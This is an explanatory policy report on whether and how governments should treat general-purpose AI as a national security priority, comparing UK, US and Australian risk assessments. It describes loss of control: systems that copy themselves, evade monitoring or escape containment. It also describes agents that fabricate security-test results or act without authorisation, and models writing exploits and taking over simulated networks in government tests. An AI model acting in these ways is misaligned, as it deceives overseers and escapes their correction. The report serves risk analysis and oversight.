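# Should governments treat general-purpose and future AI as a top-level national security issue, and how should that be organised?

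## What it means to make AI a top-level national security issue

General-purpose AI is AI that can do many kinds of task, unlike a system built for one use, such as reading medical scans. Chatbots are the familiar form, but companies also sell "agents", which carry out long pieces of work on a computer with little supervision. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the list changes every few months. Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, was a frontier model in mid-2026, and newer ones have followed. Some strong models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and no government can recall them once they are released.

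Governments now have to decide whether to treat general-purpose AI, including systems not yet built, as a top-level national security issue and, if so, which bodies should be responsible for it.

As of late 2026, the strongest AI models can write software, find exploitable flaws in it, and help build their successors. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British cyber agency, states its view of AI hacking in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That count depends heavily on how well investigators can recognise AI's part in an attack, but the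 increase is consistent with testers' findings. These abilities also soon spread beyond a few companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

"Future AI" covers everything from next spring's release to superintelligence, which usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). A US official who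 writes about "super intelligence" may therefore mean a product already on sale.

AISI is most worried about a future system that improves itself without human involvement. In the letter that Burnham cited to the committee, the institute wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", and that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. It fears loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. AISI called itself "highly uncertain" on this point, so a decision about future AI has to rest on an uncertain forecast.

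### What changes when an issue becomes top-level

In organisational terms, an issue is top-level when the head of government's security council handles it regularly and it has its own intelligence priority, budget and responsible official. More secrecy and easier access to emergency powers usually follow. Observers can check for each of these, so they are a better guide than speeches, in which leaders call many things a top priority.

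Regular attention matters because most subjects reach a head of government only in a crisis. A standing place on the agenda forces officials to prepare papers, settle disputes between ministries in advance and report on what they promised last time. In Britain, Prime Minister Burnham has announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair himself (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Like a security council, it puts AI before the head of government, but its remit covers the opportunities of AI as well as the dangers.

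An intelligence priority sets what the agencies collect and analyse. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump directed the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to prioritise foreign AI technologies and the uses and policies around them that threaten the United States. That instruction does not obviously cover a dangerous fault in a model built in California, so a country can have an AI intelligence priority while nobody collects intelligence on a large share of the risk.

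Money and staff are where governments can most easily fall short of the priority they have given AI. The British Budget allocated £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. In the US memorandum, Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities and to start building a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on. But three days earlier he had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies several new AI security tasks and no new money. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the software-flaw clearinghouse the order required it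 to set up.

Treating AI as a top-level national security issue quickly brings secrecy. NSPM-11 came with a promise of a classified annex within 90 days. Under the executive order, officials use classified tests of hacking ability to set the threshold at which a system becomes a "covered frontier model", the category that the government wants to examine before release. The think tank IAPS noted that the order did not specify which factors would count or how much the public would learn, and warned that confidence in the scheme would depend on balancing secrecy against transparency and congressional oversight. By mid-October the administration still had not published its framework for these models, as Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

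The effect on emergency powers is harder to identify, because top-level status often changes what people will tolerate more than what the law allows. Once ministers and the public accept that something threatens the country, they are less likely to resist an order for a company to withdraw a product. The US scheme is formally voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and Trump's order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner describes the arrangement as de facto licensing. It seems that governments can become able to take strong measures even when the published rules remain mild.

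Neither Britain nor the United States meets all of these criteria. In Britain, AI has the prime minister's attention and government funding, but the committee that handles it is only partly concerned with security. The United States has made AI an intelligence priority and treats it with secrecy, but has been slower to fund it.

### Three questions that people run together

A minister who declares AI a national security issue may mean that AI is a grave threat, that security bodies should lead on it, or that the government should use security methods such as secrecy. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, although people tend to argue for or against all three together.

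Britain treats cyber attack as a national security threat but responds largely through open, ordinary methods. The government plainly regards the threat as grave. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has said the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, and in late November an attack forced services of the work and pensions ministry offline. The NCSC, which has a leading part in the response, belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Some of the work surely stays secret, but the NCSC publishes advice on its website for small firms and families as well as large organisations. The main new powers are in an ordinary bill before Parliament, which would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours and would raise fines for those who neglect security. The government also plans to publish a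 national action plan on 9 December.

Britain has so far handled AI with another combination. Burnham speaks of a "dangerous tipping point", so he clearly considers the issue grave. But AISI, the body that briefed him, is a directorate of the science ministry, and he asked it to publish its letter the same afternoon. A government could treat pandemics the same way, ranking them at the top of its list of dangers while the health ministry leads and the data stay public.

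Someone can also answer no to the first question and yes to the second. They may doubt that AI will ever threaten a country's survival but still want the cyber agency to handle AI-assisted hacking, because the people who understand hacking work there.

In practice, the answer to one question affects the others. Intelligence agencies classify by habit, and a leader who has told the nation that its survival is at stake will find it awkward to leave the matter with a standards office. This is a reason to consider each question separately. Otherwise, a government that says yes to the first may accept security leadership and secrecy by default, without weighing whether either would reduce the danger.

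### Securitisation

Political scientists call the process that bundles the three together securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts, they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but focused on how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival. They thought this could happen in any of five areas: military, environmental, economic, societal or political.

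In securitisation theory, the process begins when someone with standing, such as a president, a general or a well-known scientist, tells an audience that a danger threatens the existence of something the audience values. The speaker is the securitising actor, and the valued thing, which may be the state, a way of life or humanity as a whole, is the referent object. The claim alone is a "securitising move". If the audience accepts it, the speaker wins backing for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* quotes this phrase from the book when applying the theory to migration. Securitisation requires an existential threat, urgency and a readiness to bypass established norms, according to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025). Stritzel (2007) quotes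 a later definition by Buzan and Wæver that emphasises shared belief, so that securitisation succeeds when a political community comes to treat something as a threat to survival.

Burnham warned the committee about systems that humans cannot control and said nations must come together "urgently". He asked for an agreement among the G20 countries, independent checks on developers and the passage of a bill, all well within the normal rules. His appearance therefore meets at most two of the three parts of the 1998 definition, danger and urgency. The suspension that the US government required of Anthropic looks closer to the third, action outside the normal rules, although one would need to know its legal basis to be sure.

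Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that securitising an issue does not imply a true danger to the state's survival, only that someone has portrayed it persuasively as one. A real danger can also go unsecuritised for decades if nobody with standing makes the case. Confirming or refuting AISI's letter therefore takes evidence about the AI systems themselves. It is not enough for a critic to show that politicians are securitising AI, or for an official to win the argument in cabinet. The theory's founders held that security "should be seen as a negative", according to another E-International Relations essay, because resorting to it means that ordinary politics has failed to deal with the problem. Readers should therefore expect this literature to lean against treating issues as security matters before the evidence comes in.

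The 1998 theory leaves out a middle ground between threats and normal politics, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe using a three-way scheme from later research. Calling an issue a *threat* means that it directly endangers survival, and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Calling it a *risk* means that it involves conditions that could lead to harm, and justifies precautions and safety margins. Normal politics treats the issue as one good to trade off against others. They coded 25 US texts from government departments, scientific and technical organisations, *The New York Times* and CNN, and recorded 1,135 passages under "risk", 383 under "threat" and 255 under "adversary". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. The sample is small and hand-picked, and they submitted the article in November 2024, before any of the 2026 orders, so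 it is weak evidence about the present mood in Washington. The scheme is sounder than the counts, and it lets a government treat AI as a security matter of the highest rank while still using safety margins before exceptional powers.

### The bodies involved

Similar alarm can lead to quite different machinery. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, describes a convergence in how the three talk about AI and a split in what their institutions then do. Much depends on which organisations a country already has. Most have some version of these:

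| Type of body | Its usual job | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Security council and its secretariat | Brings ministers together and chases decisions | US National Security Council |
| Defence ministry | Runs the armed forces | US Department of War (a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) |
| Interior ministry | Policing, borders, emergencies at home | US Department of Homeland Security, UK Home Office |
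| Intelligence agency | Collects and analyses secret information | US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ |
| Cyber agency | Protects networks and advises their owners | US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NCSC |
| Science or industry ministry | Research, growth, technical standards | UK science ministry, US Department of Commerce |
| Sector regulator | Supervises one industry | Bank of England, for banks |
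| AI institute | Tests advanced models | AISI, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |

"National security body" covers the first five rows. The lead body is the one organisation answerable for how the government handles an issue overall, and it can come from any row. Real arrangements mix these types. Trump gave the Treasury, a finance ministry, an important share of the work under his executive order, and in October he handed the White House's AI portfolio to the intelligence chief, who shares the new Super Intelligence Force with the head of the consumer and competition regulator (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

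The AI institutes are the newest of the government bodies involved and the easiest to misunderstand. They have extensive technical expertise but very little power, and neither the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) nor its American counterpart is a regulator. AISI stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The same post uses a new name for the American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI remained in the science ministry after "security" was added to its name.

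Managing the risks of AI is separate from managing the state's own use of it in defence and intelligence, though the two jobs share a vocabulary and are often done in the same building. The two US documents from June 2026 show the difference. Executive Order 14409 is mainly about reducing risk by hardening networks, finding software flaws and examining powerful models before release. NSPM-11 is mainly about use. In it, Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay", from several suppliers, and to make sure no company could switch them off during a mission. The memorandum also covers some risk, since it has agencies help AI companies protect their models from theft.

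The same officials are involved in both overseeing AI models and bringing them into government use. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. Under the White House memorandum, the same director helps set up a way for agencies to share the AI models they will use. An agency with both roles has an interest in a powerful new model as its examiner and as its customer. These interests can conflict, and a government that counts military adoption as progress on AI risk will have trouble seeing when they do.

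## Rating AI against other national threats

Governments use national risk assessments to rank possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, and to decide what to plan for and where to spend. This makes them a natural place to test whether AI belongs beside pandemics, war and terrorism. Britain publishes its method in some detail, and in 2025 a group of Australian researchers used it to rate AI.

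Britain's ranking is in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the National Risk Register is the external version. The latest edition of the register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

### The British method

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst version of the event that still seems plausible once officials have discarded the highly unlikely ones. Officials explained in internal guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), that without this common standard the government might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. They asked owners to base each scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent.

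A poorly chosen scenario can mislead everyone who plans from it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) reports that, in editions before 2023, planners based their pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness and assumed that a flu plan would largely work for other respiratory diseases. After Covid-19, they moved towards several varied scenarios.

The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Officials can use past data and models to estimate the chance of a flood. For an attack, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and turn the result into a single percentage.

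Impact comes next. Officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, which include human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combine these into one overall score. The 2025 edition gives these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
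| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Outside experts challenge the scores, and officials attach a confidence rating before they plot each risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. Larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks have the same impact score but a likelihood of 1% or less.

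These scales let officials compare a heatwave with a nuclear accident, but they are coarse. If the likelihood of an event rises from 6% to 24%, its likelihood score stays at 4. The top impact band has no upper limit, so an event that kills 1,500 people gets the same fatality score as one that kills half a million. Both features could hide changes in the risk from AI.

### How Britain rates AI

Britain mostly does not score AI. The register covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. Officials class AI, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. They assess chronic risks separately in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) and leave them off the matrix because they consider probabilistic assessments less effective for systemic, enduring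 problems.

The 2026 register has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios. Defence Online (2026) reported that seven risks were new, including a cyber attack on water infrastructure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, and interference in democracy. Officials link AI to cyber attacks, which it can make faster and easier for newcomers to launch. But none of the seven new risks is a loss of control over an AI system or any other AI accident.

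In February 2026, a parliamentary questioner asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science ministry's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. At least one ministry therefore tracks the danger, but a local emergency planner still cannot see from the public matrix how it compares with a pandemic.

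The planner also cannot learn much about loss of control from the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, whose AI entry does not mention it. The entry concentrates on frontier models and covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation and cyber attacks. It also notes that AI could help someone design a bioweapon. Its two long-term uncertainties are employment and an AI arms race. Ministers plan a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

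There is a good argument for spreading AI across other entries. Officials use the register to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, and a hospital without power needs generators whether a storm or AI-written malware caused the outage. Risk owners must also show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI make their own events worse. But this arrangement can conceal a common cause. Suppose better models made attacks on water, hospitals and telecoms 50% more likely in the same year. Every entry might still stay in its likelihood band, leaving the matrix unchanged. The Cabinet Office could detect this by asking risk owners for their unrounded percentages, with and without AI's contribution, and comparing them across departments.

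### The Australian exercise

Australia has no national risk assessment. In 2025 the charity Good Ancestors surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law, using a method adapted from the British one. Greg Sadler and colleagues published the full results that August as the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, gives the thresholds and most of the numbers.

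The experts rated five threats:

- Unreliable agent actions: an AI agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- Unauthorised agent actions: an agent competently does something its user never asked for, such as breaking into a database while researching a market.
- Open-weight misuse: someone strips the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.
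- Access to dangerous capabilities: a model helps people carry out cyber attacks or build CBRN weapons.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a system that copies itself, improves itself or gets past containment.

For each threat, the experts judged the chance that within five years it would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia, meaning more than 9 deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in costs. They also judged how severe the harm could be and whether existing government measures were adequate.

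The Australian exercise bases its severity bands on the same death counts as the British matrix but labels them differently. In the Australian exercise, "moderate" means 9–40 deaths, "significant" 41–200, "severe" 201–1,000 and "catastrophic" more than 1,000. On the British matrix, "moderate" means 41–200 and "significant" 201–1,000, so comparisons by label will be off by one band. Australia also has less than half Britain's population, so the same death toll is proportionally heavier there.

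| Threat | Median likelihood over five years | Experts who chose 55% or higher | Experts who expected "significant" harm or worse | Experts who called measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | Likely (55–75%) | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | Realistic probability (40–50%) | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | Likely (55–75%) | 52% | 67% | 86% |
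| Access to dangerous capabilities | Realistic probability (40–50%) | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 10–20% | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts thought everyday failures of AI agents were more likely than the rarer threats but less deadly. 9% expected catastrophic harm from unauthorised agent actions, compared with 17% for open-weight misuse, 42% for dangerous capabilities and 54% for loss of control. The median severity was "severe" for dangerous capabilities and "catastrophic" for loss of control. When asked about policy, the experts put dangerous capabilities first, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

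Some of these medians would have changed if a few experts had answered differently. If all 64 experts answered the question on open-weight misuse, 52% is 33 people, so one or two different answers would have moved the median out of "likely".

The project's researchers then compared AI with Britain's existing risks in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. They wrote that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and that other AI threats were roughly comparable to large-scale CBRN attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure. They rated all five AI threats above terrorist attacks on public transport. Between 78% and 93% of the experts considered current measures inadequate, which the researchers partly blamed on the lack of any regulator responsible for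 general-purpose AI.

### Working through one of the numbers

The experts put the chance of access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years. If the chance is the same every year, that is roughly 10–13% a year, from the formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/5), where P is the five-year probability. But the chance is unlikely to be constant, because models keep improving. The same five-year figure could mean a lower risk at first and a higher one by 2030.

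This likelihood covers any event that passes the "moderate" threshold, including a single ransomware attack costing A$21 million. The median severity of 201–1,000 deaths is a separate judgement about how bad things could get. Multiplying the two gives about 20 to 130 Australian deaths a year, but that is not a valid estimate of the expected toll.

If nine in ten of the qualifying events killed 20 people and the tenth killed 500, the average would be 68 deaths per event, and the expected toll would fall to about seven to nine a year. If one event in a hundred killed 100,000 people, that alone would push the expected toll above 100 a year. We can't tell from the survey which of these is closer to the truth, because the experts did not say how likely each level of harm was.

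The units are also inconsistent. The Strategist gives the severity as annual harm, while the severity key in the Good Ancestors submission has no time period. This matters because a problem that kills 500 people every year is much worse than an event that kills 500 once.

The same mismatch affects the comparison with pandemics. The British figure of 5–25% is the likelihood of a catastrophic scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. The Australian figure of 10–20% is the likelihood that loss of control causes at least moderate harm. For catastrophic loss of control to fall in the same 5–25% band, at least a quarter of these events would have to be catastrophic if their likelihood is 20%, or at least half if it is 10%. The comparison is defensible because the median expert expected loss of control to cause catastrophic harm, but the experts did not make the comparison directly.

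The comparison with large CBRN attacks is much weaker. British officials would treat deliberate misuse as a malicious risk and assess it over two years. Assuming a constant rate, 40–50% over five years becomes about 18–24% over two, which lowers the likelihood score from 5 to 4. Even so, the probability is at least 18 times the British figure for a larger-scale CBRN attack. Much of the gap probably comes from the low Australian threshold and the grouping of cyber attacks with weapons.

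### Asking for the whole range of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger survey, avoided the multiplication problem. It questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members typically give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic (University of Queensland, 2026). One can calculate an average harm from these estimates, provided the levels are clear enough to put numbers on.

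The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. Assuming practical, cost-effective safety measures, they still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyber attacks, and all 24 above 5%.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the estimates imply a lower chance than that, but few people making plans for 2030 act as if they believed it was anywhere near that high.

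Part of the explanation may be how catastrophe is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives examples such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale harm like the collapse of democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The results would not distinguish an expert who gave 10% because of financial losses from one who gave 10% because of mass death. MIT's researchers write that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths, but less obvious for a large loss spread across the world economy.

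### American assessments

The United States has looked much further ahead in assessing AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the government to assess threats that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause human extinction over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security turned to the research organisation RAND, whose *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Henry Willis and colleagues, examined AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

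Researchers can estimate how often asteroids strike and volcanoes erupt from astronomical and geological records, but no comparable records exist for AI. The RAND researchers treated AI largely as something that could amplify other dangers, including war and pandemics, and emphasised how uncertain their assessment was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, similarly describes increasingly capable AI as worsening existing risks, including cyber operations and the spread of CBRN weapons. A 30-year period allows for systems that nobody has built yet, and it is too long to help a minister decide what to fund next year.

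The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence included a section on technological challenges for the first time in its annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026. According to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), the document treats technology as a geopolitical competition, with AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. On that reading, the danger is that a rival gets ahead. An official who treated the assessment as a ranking of AI risks could easily overlook the possibility of an accident at an American company, and could even conclude that moving faster would remedy every AI risk.

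### Where the method struggles

These ratings all depend on whom the organisers ask. Good Ancestors argues for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, and it chose the panel and defined the threats. The answers may still be right, but experts who think the subject is overblown are less likely to take part in such a survey. The Delphi panel was broader, with corporate risk managers and government policymakers as well as academics and staff of AI safety institutes. The two studies are not fully independent, because a researcher at MIT FutureTech, which ran the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian report.

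The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security professionals with experience in areas such as intelligence, military planning and CBRN risks. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reported that 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI, so alarm is not confined to people who work on AI safety. However, because each respondent used a personal limit, someone who estimated a 1% chance and would tolerate 0.5% counts the same as someone who estimated 50%. The result therefore cannot go on a risk matrix.

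A government could reduce the problem by drawing its panel from several fields, publishing how it chose the members and reporting the spread of answers as well as the median. It could also compare the panel's forecasts with what happens. The Australian experts' forecasts can be checked in 2030, and their prediction about unreliable agents should be testable well before then. If AI agents have not caused A$20 million of damage in Australia by 2029, the panel was probably too pessimistic.

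Missing base rates are harder to fix. British officials want a scenario grounded in data, intelligence or precedent, and a full loss of control has no precedent. Experts have to estimate its likelihood from laboratory tests, analogies and theory, and two careful people can reach figures that differ by a factor of a hundred. A gap that large could cover most of a five-band scale. Officials can show this uncertainty by drawing a long line through the point plotted on the matrix, as the register already allows. Leaving the risk off the matrix avoids a spurious number, but ministers may mistake its absence for a low rating.

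The fixed periods create another difficulty. Two years is reasonable for a terrorist group whose plans may change next month, but it means that a British official rating AI-assisted attacks in 2026 need not consider the models of 2029, although building a testing body or training its staff could take that long. Loss of control has no human attacker, so it would presumably get the five-year period used for accidents. Even then, the risk's owner would have to discard scenarios that seemed highly unlikely, which may include the most dangerous ones.

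Officials also have to decide how many entries AI should have. Britain has one chronic entry, while the Australian exercise used five threats and the Delphi study used 24 risks. Officials cannot write one sensible scenario for a single AI entry, because a fabricated security test and a runaway system have little in common. But they may count the same event twice if there are many entries. For example, if a terrorist used a modified open-weight model to make a pathogen, the Australian exercise could have counted it as open-weight misuse or as access to dangerous capabilities. A workable compromise would be to score AI-assisted attacks within the existing cyber and CBRN entries and give loss of control its own entry, because no existing one covers it.

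### Using capabilities to trigger a new rating

When nobody can give a credible probability for a threat, officials can decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes certain AI capabilities as precursors to risk, and frontier AI companies already test for them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

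Companies have already announced that their models reached such thresholds. In August 2025, Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning threshold for CBRN risk, meaning the risk that a model significantly helps an attacker with few resources. OpenAI gave similar warnings about its systems. British officials can now update their assessment of a risk as often as the evidence requires, but their published method does not automatically trigger a rescoring of the CBRN entries after an announcement like Google's.

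A trigger of this kind needs a named capability, a threshold, a body to measure it, a list of register entries to reconsider and a deadline. For cyber attacks, the threshold might be that a model can break into a realistic company network from start to finish without human help. Once testers confirmed that a model could do this, the owners of the infrastructure entries would have, say, six weeks to rescore them. This fits the existing method because officials already rate an attacker's capability separately from intent and the target's weaknesses, so only the capability estimate would change at first.

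The deadline should reflect how quickly capabilities spread. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so officials who see a closed model cross the threshold should expect a freely available equivalent within the year. They should also look at results with the safeguards removed. Good Ancestors cites research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before researchers removed their safeguards and about 95% afterwards.

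For loss of control, the signs to watch would include a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, evade monitoring or improve its successor with little human involvement. Officials could use these signs together to judge whether last year's estimate of the risk still applies to current systems, though none of them yields a probability.

Triggers can also fail if a company tests late, or if officials quietly raise a threshold just before a popular model reaches it. Publishing the thresholds where secrecy rules allow, and the date each was crossed, would make both problems easier to notice. If models passed several thresholds and no score changed, Parliament would have good reason to ask the risk owners why. Officials would also need a way to lower a score when defences improve, because a system that only raised ratings would soon lose the trust of the people who use it to set budgets.

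## The case for giving national security bodies responsibility

A government can rate AI among its gravest risks and still leave responsibility for it with a science ministry. People who want defence, intelligence or cyber agencies to take responsibility need further arguments, and since 2024 they have mostly relied on five. Some of them want the state to run AI development itself, while others would be satisfied if an intelligence agency helped companies prevent theft.

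### Models already have capabilities of military weight

Some AI models can find and exploit software flaws at a level that used to take a state's hackers or a very good private team. One argument is that governments normally put capabilities of military importance under security bodies, so they should put these models there too.

The usual evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first released only to selected companies and software developers through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD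 machine that answered an ordinary internet connection. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is much better than the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. This ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than deliberate training, so any developer whose models get better at programming should expect something similar.

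Anthropic has an interest in impressive results, but a government tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a jump in hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time. No model could complete one before April 2025. It also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. A month later, a newer version did this in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation, of a network with industrial equipment, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell from the first round whether it would get into a well-defended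 network.

In July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review. The model worked mostly on its own, supervised by a researcher who did not specialise in that kind of cryptography, and the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work needed to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

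Nobody was using HAWK, and its larger keys remain impractical to attack. Its designers withdrew it from the competition, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), written for the security company Entrust. Wetmore finds the episode encouraging because the public review was meant to find such flaws before anyone relied on the scheme. Human researchers had likewise broken an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

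There are also doubts about how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI researchers reviewed the public evidence and estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but they were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws. Organisations with access recorded many more serious flaws that spring, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

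Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to fix bugs before they ship their code. Until then, unpatched flaws are a danger, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote, more than 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that operators of power and water systems sometimes leave software unpatched for years, because they cannot stop the machinery or because the supplier has gone out of business.

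The capability is real, and newer models have extended it. The argument's weaker premise is that governments put everything of military importance under security bodies. Private companies and volunteers maintain most of the software in question and have to repair it, and a civilian standards agency ran the competition that HAWK was in. Security bodies know a good deal about who is attacking and how. That is a strong reason to involve them in cyber defence, but it does not show that they should be responsible for the models.

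### Judging weapons risk takes secret knowledge

If a model gives a detailed answer to a question about nuclear weapon design, someone has to judge whether the answer would work or only sounds plausible. Most of the people who can tell work for the government or its laboratories, and they cannot publish the correct answers for others to check against. The argument is that if only these people can judge the danger, the bodies that employ them should be responsible for doing so.

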